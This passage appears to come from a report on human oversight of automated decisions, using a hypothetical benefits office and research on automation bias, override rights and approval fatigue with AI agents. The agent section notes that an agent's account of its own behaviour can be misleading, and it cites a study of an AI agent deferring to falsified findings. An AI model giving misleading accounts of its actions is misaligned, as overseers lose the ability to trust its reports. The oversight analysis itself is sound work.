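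The benefits office has no such perfect model. If its reviewers had only a "confirm" button, all 100 wrong recommendations would go out each week. If reviewers with an override catch 40 of these, the override reduces mistakes as long as they overturn fewer than 40 of the 1,900 correct refusals, or about 2 per cent. Above that, the office would make fewer mistakes without the override. It might still keep the override, because a wrongful refusal can make someone lose their home, while a wrongful payment usually costs the office money.

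Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can safely remove useless options as long as people keep a meaningful choice. They also warn that this may tempt designers to offer pseudo-options, which change nothing. In the last video of their study, none of the available actions could have saved the drone, yet people who had several to choose from still felt more responsible for the crash. Their sense of responsibility apparently depended on how many buttons they saw, whether or not any of them worked. This suggests that the danger is greater than the researchers say. An employer could produce the same effect, deliberately or by accident. A reviewer with a "return" button that does nothing may blame herself for refusals she could not stop.

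Removing every choice has its own risks. *Give Me a Choice* describes a case study of loan officers whose main job was to enter information into an AI system and tell applicants its decisions. They began to manipulate the information to influence the results. Some may have been helping good applicants get loans, but nobody reviewing the decisions could tell whether they were.

The office should either give reviewers at least two options that lead to different results or stop calling the step a review. If the model does better without the reviewers, the manager who removed the override should answer for the refusals, and the reviewers would be more useful elsewhere.

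### Answering for the result or for how one decided

If divided work weakens responsibility, an obvious remedy is to tell people they will have to answer for what they do. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias*. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without using the available evidence against it. Participants who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less of this bias. They missed fewer problems that the automated aid failed to flag, and followed fewer of its wrong instructions.

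It matters what people have to account for. The reviewers in the benefits office answer to their team leader for 250 cases a week and for errors found on appeal. The case count rewards speed, and the error count is a very poor measure of accuracy. Each reviewer receives about 12.5 wrong recommendations a week. If one in ten wrongly refused claimants appeals, a reviewer who confirms everything without looking will have about five errors found on appeal in four weeks. A careful colleague who catches half of the wrong recommendations will still average two or three, and with numbers this small will sometimes have more than the careless reviewer.

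Holding people accountable for outcomes also punishes them for bad luck. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, dictators who delegated to the die lost 2.98 points when it came up unfair and 0.56 when it came up fair, although they had made the same decision. A reviewer judged by outcomes learns to fear the cases that might come back to them, which aren't always the ones that need the most care.

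Accountability for process means having to explain how you reached a decision. The team leader could pick five of a reviewer's cases each week and ask what she looked at, what evidence went against the recommendation and why she confirmed it. This would quickly expose a reviewer who never opens the payslip, even if all five refusals were correct. It would also protect a reviewer who asked the right questions about a payslip but was misled because it was forged.

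The drawback is that people can follow a procedure perfectly and still get bad results. If the procedure doesn't mention back payments, a reviewer can answer every question well and still refuse the same kind of valid claim every week. She may also start writing reasons to please the team leader. That risk is smaller if he chooses cases at random, doesn't say beforehand what he thinks of them, and knows enough about income rules to notice a weak answer.

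It seems best to use both, for different people. Reviewers can reasonably answer for how they handled individual cases, since they control that. The manager should answer for the proportion of wrong refusals across the office, because she can change the threshold, the screen and the procedure. Luck matters much less over 2,000 refusals a week than over 250.

### Feeling responsible and acting on it

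The experiments give less support than one might expect to the idea that people who feel more responsible do better work. In the drone study, the people who felt least responsible were the most accurate, because the AI had already made the decision for them. Hüholt and Szech found that people who kept the donation decision felt more responsible, but the choice had no right answer, so this can't show that they decided better.

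In a passage that Blass quotes, by contrast, Milgram wrote that many of his participants felt they ought to stop but couldn't act on that conviction. Seeing the experimenter leave the room or a colleague refuse first would probably have helped them more than being told that the shocks were wrong.

Behaviour can also change greatly without a clear change in feeling. Köbis and colleagues asked participants many questions about moral emotions and found no clear pattern in the answers, although honesty fell from 95 per cent under one way of reporting to 15 per cent under another. In the studies with language models, 74 per cent of participants, including most of those who had cheated, said afterwards that they would rather do the task themselves next time.

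A sense of responsibility probably matters most for what no instruction covers. A phone agent who feels partly responsible for wrong refusals may write down the eleventh complaint about back pay and take it to the manager. If the manager never replies, that feeling will mostly make her miserable. An office that surveys how responsible its staff feel should therefore also count how often reviewers open the payslip, how often they hold a refusal, and what happens to the claims they hold. High scores from people who never hold a refusal may mean that they see no mistakes, or that they see mistakes but don't think they can stop them.

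## Checking AI output: how many errors people catch

The benefits office needs two rates to judge whether reviewers held the right refusals, because the number held doesn't show this. The detection rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that a reviewer catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of its correct outputs that she overrides. Neither rate means much alone. For example, a reviewer who overrode every output would have a perfect detection rate.

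### Forty errors caught and sixty missed

If the reviewers have a detection rate of 40 per cent and a false alarm rate of 3 per cent, they reverse 40 of the week's 100 wrong refusals and miss the other 60. They also reverse 57 of the 1,900 correct ones, so more than half of their 97 overrides are mistakes.

After the review, the office has made 117 wrong decisions, compared with 100 if it had followed the model. The review may still be worthwhile, because the two kinds of mistake aren't equally harmful. Overall accuracy is therefore a bad way to judge reviewers. These reviewers get about 94 per cent of cases right, which is less than the 95 per cent a colleague would get by confirming every refusal without reading it.

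Errors become harder to catch as they become rarer. Suppose the supplier improves the model so that only 10 of the 2,000 recommendations are wrong, and the reviewers' detection rate and false override rate stay the same. They will catch 4 errors and reverse about 60 correct refusals, so only about one override in 16 will be right. A reviewer who learns that 15 of her last 16 overrides were mistakes will probably override less, and then her detection rate will fall. She will also see a wrong recommendation only about once in 24 hours of work, a tenth as often as before.

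To catch rare errors reliably, she needs evidence that seldom appears in correct cases. She now doubts 40 per cent of wrong cases and 3 per cent of correct ones, so her doubts are about 13 times as common in wrong cases. That ratio is too low when correct cases outnumber wrong ones by 199 to 1. If the words "back pay" appeared on half of the misread payslips and on one in 1,000 of those read correctly, they would be 500 times as common in wrong cases, and about 70 per cent of overrides based on them would be right.

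A second reviewer could check the 1,903 refusals that the first one confirmed. If she also catches 40 per cent of the errors that reach her, 36 of the original 100 get through. This assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently, which is unlikely if they use the same screen. If neither opens the payslip, neither will notice that £2,400 covers three months. If the second reviewer catches only a tenth of the errors the first one missed, 54 get through. The second check takes about 228 hours a week in either case, which is 9.5 hours for each extra error caught at the 40 per cent rate and 38 hours at the lower rate.

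### Wrong suggestions in social services and medicine

The 40 per cent figure is invented, and no study gives a rate that every office could use. The closest evidence comes from *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), a study of 125 caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance. Each caseworker was given 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 answered alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance so they could vary how many were wrong, from none to 21.

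The caseworkers who answered alone got 49 per cent of the questions right. Those whose chatbot made at most two mistakes got 76 per cent right, which is a large improvement. The effect of wrong suggestions is clearest in the 35 questions for which at least some caseworkers saw one:

| Difficulty of the question | Right answers without a suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
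|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

On the easy questions, wrong suggestions misled many people who would otherwise have known the answer, though only four of the 35 questions were easy. Caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04), and they followed roughly 70 per cent of its suggestions whether it was good or bad. So they missed right answers even when the chatbot was always correct, scoring 65 per cent on hard questions when they could have scored 100 by following it.

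The researchers chose difficult questions and asked participants not to look anything up. In an office, a caseworker could open the policy manual, but might have less time than the roughly 37 seconds participants typically spent on each question. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over time in a 14-week pilot, so some of the benefit may not last.

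Specialists can be misled too. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

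In a later study of brain scans, experience helped more. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who each read 20 scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 per cent. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63 per cent. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, which is too few to conclude that experts are immune to the AI's errors.

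*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a smaller effect among medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI, they changed their minds only 67 times about whether the figure was above 25 per cent. They corrected themselves in 29 of these and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, about 7 per cent of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right, so the experts must have followed more than 7 per cent of its wrong advice.

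*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that both members of the American public and cadets at the US Military Academy discounted correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The public followed incorrect advice in 9 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. The experiment didn't test whether people overlook problems that the AI doesn't mention, which is how the correction clerk missed the misread payslip.

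The choice of participants may explain some of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Most of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts doing unfamiliar tasks. The other four all tested experts on work like their own. This is mildly encouraging for the benefits office, whose reviewers know the rules. However, experiments usually contain far more errors than office work does. Almost a third of the suggestions in the main part of the mammography study were wrong, compared with one in 20 at the benefits office, so the office's reviewers have less reason to stay suspicious.

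### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

Reviewers can't detect some errors by looking at a single case. If a model rejects one group's claims slightly too often, each rejection may come with a plausible reason, and the pattern appears only across hundreds of claims.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates with the help of simulated language models, some of them racially biased. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that people chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they worked alone or with a neutral model. When the model was moderately biased, their choices showed the same bias, and when it was severely biased, they chose the candidates it favoured about 90 per cent of the time.

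The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) tested professionals on a similar problem and published its report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, in 2025. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants", who each did as many sums as they could in five minutes. Each applicant also received a loan, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

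Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the applicants they chose had done well. About a third decided alone, a third with the fair AI and a third with the generic AI. The screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. The researchers also told the people using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

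The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. When they decided alone, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women and Italians.

Yet the professionals didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. Even so, a weak influence can change who gets hired if it always pushes in the same direction. The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices about as much with an AI as without one, so the final choices reflected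 both their biases and some of the AI's.

The experiment's stakes were only a few euros, and it lacked the policies a bank would have. But interviews with 13 of the participants suggest that such policies would be a weak safeguard. The professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They thought they were better than an AI at judging an applicant's softer qualities, and wanted more guidance on when to override it. They also complained that nobody told them how their decisions had turned out. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that organisations should monitor outcomes and stop relying on individual overseers to prevent discrimination.

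Field data from Denmark are more favourable to human involvement. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, a job portal where Kaya works. For each vacancy, recruiters could look through 100 candidates recommended by AI or skip them and search the CV database themselves. Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, so a score of 1 means parity. The AI's top candidates scored 0.70. Recruiters who skipped the list scored 0.81, and those who looked at it scored 0.85.

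The candidates that recruiters contacted from the AI's list scored 0.79 for balance between women and men, while those they found in their own searches after looking at the list scored 0.88. So the recruiters improved the balance partly by rejecting some of the AI's suggestions, but they did better still when they looked for candidates it hadn't suggested. The comparison isn't random, because recruiters chose which vacancies to use the list for. The scores also don't measure whether recruiters contacted the best candidates.

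### When people improve on the machine

In a study published in 2024, Sele and Chugunova found that people reviewing estimates were less likely to adjust those with large errors, and tended to change them by less when they did. They asked 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. Students got a short profile of each person and could use an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The researchers explain in *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs) that letting students adjust the estimates made the model more popular but the final predictions less accurate. The students had little information that could have shown them which estimates were far off.

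*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI did better, the combination was 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One research team found both patterns with the same experimental design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. In classifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the combination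 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

Combinations of people and AI also did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at choosing between options, although the average gain on creative tasks could have been due to chance. The results varied greatly between experiments, and the researchers could explain only some of the variation. But the caseworkers in Los Angeles fit the pattern. Working alone, they were less accurate than even the worst chatbot. With the best chatbots, they did much better than they had alone, but still worse than the chatbots themselves.

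For the benefits office, this means finding out what reviewers can do better than the model. With the payslip open, they might well do better on back payments and worse on ordinary wages.

### What the child-welfare workers could see

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since 2016, a model has given most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that a technical fault had caused errors in some of the model's inputs. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses this accident to compare the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen.

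Workers' decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers referred for investigation almost 60 per cent of those whose risk was underestimated, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. Investigators then accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, but only 15 per cent of the others, which suggests that the workers' concern was justified.

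Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. The system labelled the highest-risk reports "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated. Workers sent 66 per cent of all reports with this label for investigation, and 57 per cent of those that had it by mistake, which is a real but fairly small difference. A correct score is also not the same as a correct decision, because workers are supposed to consider things the model leaves out.

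De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers could catch the errors because they had other information. They had heard the call, and they could look up the family's history in the county's records, which were still right when the model's inputs were wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the county introduced the score, so they knew how to read the records without it.

A worker could reach a sensible decision from the call and the records, giving the score only limited weight, without noticing that the score was wrong. The benefits reviewer can't do this without the payslip, because all her other information comes from the same misreading. The study looked back at real decisions, so it can't separate the effects of records, training and time. It also doesn't show whether workers hired after 2016 would do as well.

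### Ways to arrange the check

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, according to earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). But it doesn't eliminate it. The medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* had made their own estimates and still gave up 38 correct ones. At the benefits office, a reviewer could enter the amount and period from the payslip before the recommendation appears, and the software could hold the refusal if they don't match the recorded income, so she would not have to defend her first judgement against the model. Checking every refusal this way would take a lot of time, so the office might start with irregular incomes. The method suits work that involves establishing a fact. The Danish recruiters did well even though they saw the AI's list before they searched, but they were looking for additional candidates, and no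 single answer was correct.

Explanations have a weaker record. Vaccaro and colleagues found that they made no significant difference on average. *Trusting the Tool* cites work in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other work in which they reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. The explanation "Refused because income exceeds £1,800" only repeats the mistake. A link that opens the payslip at the line the program read would let the reviewer check the figure in seconds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were also less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

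The workers in Allegheny County saw only a score, but more detail might not have helped them. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the model's inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from opening the original records. An explanation should therefore direct people to the source document rather than replace it.

Displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis either. It can help only if the system is less confident when it is wrong. The payslip reader didn't flag the back payment, so a confidence score would have given the reviewer another reason to confirm the refusal. A designer could instead withhold recommendations that the system is unsure about. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that this approach reduced harm overall in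 a study of clinicians but led to more missed cases. The office shouldn't treat the remaining recommendations as safe.

A second reviewer is worth paying for only if she can catch errors the first one misses. None of these studies measures how much two benefits reviewers' mistakes would overlap, so the office would have to test this itself. Two reviewers could read the same 200 refusals separately, and a specialist could then decide every case. If the second reviewer catches few of the errors the first one missed, the office should change what she sees before it hires more people, because a second reviewer who gets the same summary as the first adds little to the check. She could instead receive the payslip and the claimant's own explanation, without the recommendation or her colleague's decision.

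Automated checks are best for facts that software can compare. For example, a simple rule can compare this month's pay with last month's on every claim. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend giving AI only the parts of a decision that it clearly does better than people. However, only three of their 106 experiments tried dividing a task in advance, and the average gain wasn't statistically significant. Using another AI as the checker doesn't guarantee an independent opinion. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a pilot study, an AI agent's response to false medical findings depended on the findings' supposed source.

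Some offices may be better off without a human check on every case. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that anyone who advertises a "human in the loop" should be asked what effect that person has and what the evidence is. If reviewers add nothing, keeping them gives the model undeserved credibility.

The benefits office could use a rule to decide which refusals its reviewers check most closely. Suppose that 300 of the 2,000 refusals involve a sharp change in pay, and that these include 60 of the 100 errors. One in five of these refusals is then wrong, compared with one in 20 overall. Reviewers could spend 20 minutes on each and still have almost five minutes for each of the other 1,700. If they caught 80 per cent of the errors in the 300 and 30 per cent of those in the rest, they would stop 60 wrong refusals a week instead of 40, in the same working hours. If the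 office checked only the 300, it would save 140 hours a week, but 12 more people a week would wrongly lose their housing support.

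## Giving workers the authority and time to intervene

A reviewer who works out that £2,400 is three months' back pay has caught the error, but the refusal letter still goes out at 5 p.m. unless she stops it. She needs permission to hold the refusal, time to do it, and some confidence that her team leader won't punish her for it. In most experiments on detection, participants could disagree with the AI in one click, and no manager objected. Reviewers in a real office may therefore notice some errors without stopping them.

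### Interventions, and who should hold them

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) treats an intervention as an exceptional, temporary change to what an automated system does, after which the system goes back to normal. An emergency stop shuts the system down and may require an awkward restart. Some lorry drivers switch off their automatic emergency braking near motorway slip roads, where cars cutting in can trigger it unnecessarily, and then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann would give them a button that suspends the braking system for a set time.

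He ranks interventions by how much planning they take. For decisions about individual cases there are six levels, which could look like this in the benefits office:

1. Reject a recommendation for now, and let the model score the claim again when another payslip arrives.
2. Reject or change the decision in the current case.
3. Change the data or rules for the current case, for example by correcting the income from £2,400 to £800 a month.
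4. Change them as an experiment, to see how the recommendation responds.
5. Change how the system treats a certain type of case for a while, such as claims with a sudden rise in pay.
6. Change several connected cases at once, taking account of how each affects the others.

Herrmann derived these levels from a theory of how people plan their actions and did not test them on workers. He also says nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind, which makes the idea hard to evaluate. The ranking is still useful for deciding who should be able to do what. The table gives one possible arrangement and adds escalation and a complete stop.

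| Intervention | Who can use it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a fact | Correction clerks and reviewers | They must link the document that supports the correction |
| Pause one refusal | Anyone who handles the claim, including letter clerks and phone agents | Five working days |
| Override one refusal | Reviewers and irregular-income officers | A short written reason |
| Escalate a case | Anyone who handles the claim | The person who receives it must reply within two days |
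| Pause one type of refusal | Any reviewer for a day, then only the service manager | The manager must extend or lift the pause |
| Stop all refusals | A team leader for a day, then only the service manager | The head of the office hears about it the same day |

The narrower an intervention is and the easier it is to undo, the more people can safely be given the authority to make it. If a letter clerk pauses one refusal by mistake, one person waits longer for an answer. A one-day pause on refusals involving a sharp change in pay would delay about 60 letters, and by the figures used for the risk rule, 12 of those would be wrong. Stopping every refusal would delay 400 letters, of which only 20 would be wrong.

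Pauses can also harm claimants. While a claim is on hold, the claimant can't appeal or look for help elsewhere, as they could with a refusal letter. That is a good reason for a time limit, but the office shouldn't copy Herrmann's automatic return to normal. Emergency braking makes the lorry safer when it comes back on, whereas a benefits system that resumed by itself would send the refusal because nobody had looked at it in time, so an expired pause should go to a named supervisor.

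Frequent interventions of the same kind suggest that the system needs a permanent change. Herrmann assigns this job to management, along with setting rules on who may intervene and under what conditions, and telling other people whose work the change affects. In the benefits office, the eleventh override for back pay in a month should lead to a new check on the payslip reader. The phone agent also needs to see that a claim is on hold, or she will tell the caller that the office has refused it.

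### Polish job centres and the override that few people used

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The system followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. The software answered eight of its 24 questions from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. The third profile, which covered roughly a third of the unemployed, gave people almost no access to the usual programmes. They couldn't appeal against their profile, so they relied heavily on the counsellor's power to change it.

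Labour ministry figures reported in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* show that almost half of counsellors (49.3 per cent) had changed a profile at least once, but that they changed only 0.58 per cent of all profiles, or about one in 170. Their later study, *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), put the share below 4 per cent. Many counsellors evidently knew how to override the system and had found that it worked, so something else must have stopped them from doing it more often.

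One obstacle was the extra work. A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, but accepting the computer's answer required no justification. The software also displayed a highlighted warning that it recorded every change.

Counsellors also had little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. The average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, and in 2015 most took no more than four, which left at most 15 seconds for each of the 16 questions. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives lack of time as the main reason counsellors rarely departed from the result, and adds that they feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

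The ministry's guidance may have made this worse. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, it told counsellors that they could change a profile when a person's attitude didn't seem to match their answers. This directed counsellors' attention to people who might be cheating and away from people the formula had misjudged. The law let counsellors override profiles, but the EDPS reports that they lacked clear guidelines on when to do so, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited it because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

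This evidence doesn't show how much each obstacle mattered. A low override rate also doesn't prove that counsellors were letting mistakes through, because a very accurate system would need few corrections, though it is hard to believe that this one was so accurate. The ministry had tuned the formula to put fixed proportions of people into each profile, and AlgorithmWatch cites a government evaluation in which 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted it changed.

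Counsellors could also influence the result through the answers they entered. The system offered 22 possible obstacles to finding work, but homelessness wasn't one of them. Some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" for a homeless person, whichever seemed closest. Choosing an answer didn't count as an override and required no justification. Because the ministry had made the official override unattractive, counsellors probably exercised some of their judgement through these answers instead, where nobody could review it.

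In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that research on oversight has concentrated on the mental limitations that lead people to rely too much on automated systems, and has neglected the conditions they work in. She groups the conditions in the Polish case under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because training counsellors to resist automation bias would not have given them longer interviews or changed their manager's mind.

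The overrides did not end the system either. The government decided to abolish it after campaigners and the human rights commissioner criticized it and the constitutional court ruled that parliament should have specified which personal data the system could use.

### Permission to disagree, and protection afterwards

Two workplaces can use similar software and give workers very different amounts of authority. Call-centre agents in India told the non-profit Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* project about software that monitored their calls, suggested solutions and prompted them to speak more quietly. Some employers wanted agents to treat these prompts as suggestions, while others expected agents to follow them except, perhaps, in extreme circumstances. Agents in both groups remembered prompts they thought were wrong, but those who could use their own judgement felt they had more control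 over the quality of their service.

Some of the employers used the software's scores only for coaching, so an agent could ignore advice that didn't fit the call. Others used them in performance evaluations, often without the context that would have explained them, and an agent who had good reasons for ignoring a prompt could lose marks for it. The research relies on workers' accounts and doesn't measure whether customers got better help, but it does suggest asking how disagreeing with the software affects a worker's evaluation.

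The EDPS says that people can exercise real control over a system only if they don't fear explicit or implicit consequences for overriding it. It also counts stable contracts, fair wages and healthy hours among the conditions for oversight. Workers whose contracts are about to end have an obvious reason to avoid raising objections. The EDPS warns about the situation of content moderators who work for subcontractors and have to judge in seconds whether flagged material is harmful, often without psychological support.

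The benefits office could promise that no reviewer will face discipline for holding a refusal on a stated ground, even if the refusal turns out to be correct. The promise shouldn't cover a reviewer who approves her cousin's claim, or who holds every case to avoid deciding any. The team leader should also ask about confirmed refusals as often as about overrides. If he questions only overrides, reviewers will learn that they can avoid questions by agreeing with the model, much as the Polish counsellors could learn from the green warning.

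Reviewers will believe the promise when they see somebody benefit from it. Herrmann says employees need to know that colleagues and supervisors will recognise their interventions. A team leader could begin the weekly meeting by describing a refusal that a reviewer put on hold for a good reason, even though the refusal proved correct, and say that he would want her to do the same again.

### Disputes over insurance claims in the United States

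In 2023 ProPublica reported that software at the American health insurer Cigna picked out claims in which the treatment didn't match an accepted diagnosis, and that company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Internal documents showed that the doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, whereas checking each claim for 12 minutes would have taken about 60,000 hours. Cigna said that the process speeds up payment for routine treatments and takes place after patients have received them. Policyholders sued the company in California later that year.

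The case against UnitedHealth is more about authority. Patients' families allege that the insurer used a program called nH Predict to cut off payment for nursing care after a hospital stay, and that it disciplined employees who departed from the program's predictions. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. He ruled only on whether the case could go ahead, so the ruling isn't evidence that the alleged discipline took place.

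### Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, choosing for itself which files to open or which programs to run. Many agents ask for approval before some of these steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the person who answers is usually trying to get their own work done while supervising the agent. After many requests, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

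People who must approve an agent's actions before it proceeds have plenty of authority, but they struggle to work out what they are agreeing to. An agent can produce plans, notes on its reasoning and records of its tool use faster than anyone can read them. Its account of its own behaviour can also be misleading, so reading the explanation beside the "approve" button is a weak check.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced software developers who oversaw coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They could rely too much on the agent when working slightly outside their expertise, for example in a new programming language. They also became distant from the code they had to review, which made even simple problems harder to fix.

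These shortcuts save time and are often reasonable, but they would miss the benefits office's main error. Suppose an agent there says it will read the payslip, compare the income with the limit and draft a letter. The plan is sensible, and a test that the income field contains a number would pass, but the man would still lose his housing support.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to slow users down at important moments and help them understand what the agent has been doing. Employers should rotate people out of the supervising role and teach them to recognise fatigue. Their position paper draws on earlier research and users' own accounts. It makes a good case that approval fatigue exists, but it can't establish how many requests it takes for fatigue to set in.

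An employer can give supervisors more time for each decision by reducing the number of approval requests. If an agent asks for approval 60 times an hour and its supervisor spends 20 seconds on each request, she spends 20 minutes in total. If only four of the 60 steps would be hard to undo, such as sending a letter or changing a payment, the agent could ask about only those four, and she could spend five minutes on each. The agent would carry out the other 56 without asking and keep a record that would let someone reverse them.

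Someone has to decide in advance which steps are harmless, which is risky. Mitchell and colleagues note that nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, and that several harmless steps can add up to a harmful one. For example, an agent may do no harm by opening a claimant's medical letter or drafting an email to his landlord, unless the draft quotes the letter. The approval screen for the email should therefore show what the agent has read as well as the draft.

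Agents also increase the amount of work that needs checking. If a team's output doubles and its reviewers work the same hours, each piece gets half as much of their time. A manager who requires staff to use agents is therefore also deciding how carefully they can review the results, unless she hires more reviewers or lets some of the extra output wait.

### The time budget

The EDPS advises organisations to base review time on the kind of judgement involved. Someone can confirm almost immediately that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to decide whether the driver is breaking the law. Suppose a full check in the benefits office takes 12 minutes. In that time, the reviewer opens the payslip, checks what period it covers, compares the income and rent with the rules, and records the fact that decided the case.

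Full checks of all 2,000 refusals would take 400 hours a week. The eight reviewers have 240 hours, enough for 1,200 full checks, so the other 800 refusals would go out unread. The table compares the main ways of dealing with the shortage, assuming that the current 7.2-minute check catches 40 per cent of wrong refusals and a full check catches 60 per cent. The last row uses the rates given earlier for splitting the reviewers' time by risk.

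| Arrangement | Reviewers' hours a week | Wrong refusals prevented, out of 100 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check of all 2,000 | 240 | 40 | Reviewers rarely have time to open the payslip |
| Full check of 1,200 chosen at random | 240 | 36 | Nobody reads the other 800 |
| Full check of all 2,000 | 400 | 60 | Six more reviewers |
| Refuse only 1,200, check them fully and pay the other 800 | 240 | 76 | About 760 people receive money they aren't entitled to |
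| 20 minutes each for the 300 riskiest, about 5 for the rest | 240 | 60 | Depends on a good rule for choosing the 300 |

Checking fewer cases more carefully doesn't always prevent more errors. If the office chose its 1,200 cases at random, it would prevent fewer wrong refusals than it does now, because 40 of them would be among the 800 cases that nobody read.

Hiring is the simplest solution. At 30 hours each, the office would need 14 reviewers. It would probably object to the cost, because it bought the system to save money. But if the savings depend on reviewers not having time to read the file, the office is saving money by skipping the review.

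Refusing fewer claims prevents the most wrong refusals, but at £600 a month each, one week's 760 undeserved awards would cost £456,000 a month. The office could instead leave the 800 claims undecided until a reviewer was free. This would add 800 claims to the queue every week, about 40 of them valid. Leaving claims undecided makes more sense as a temporary measure, for example while the supplier repairs the payslip reader.

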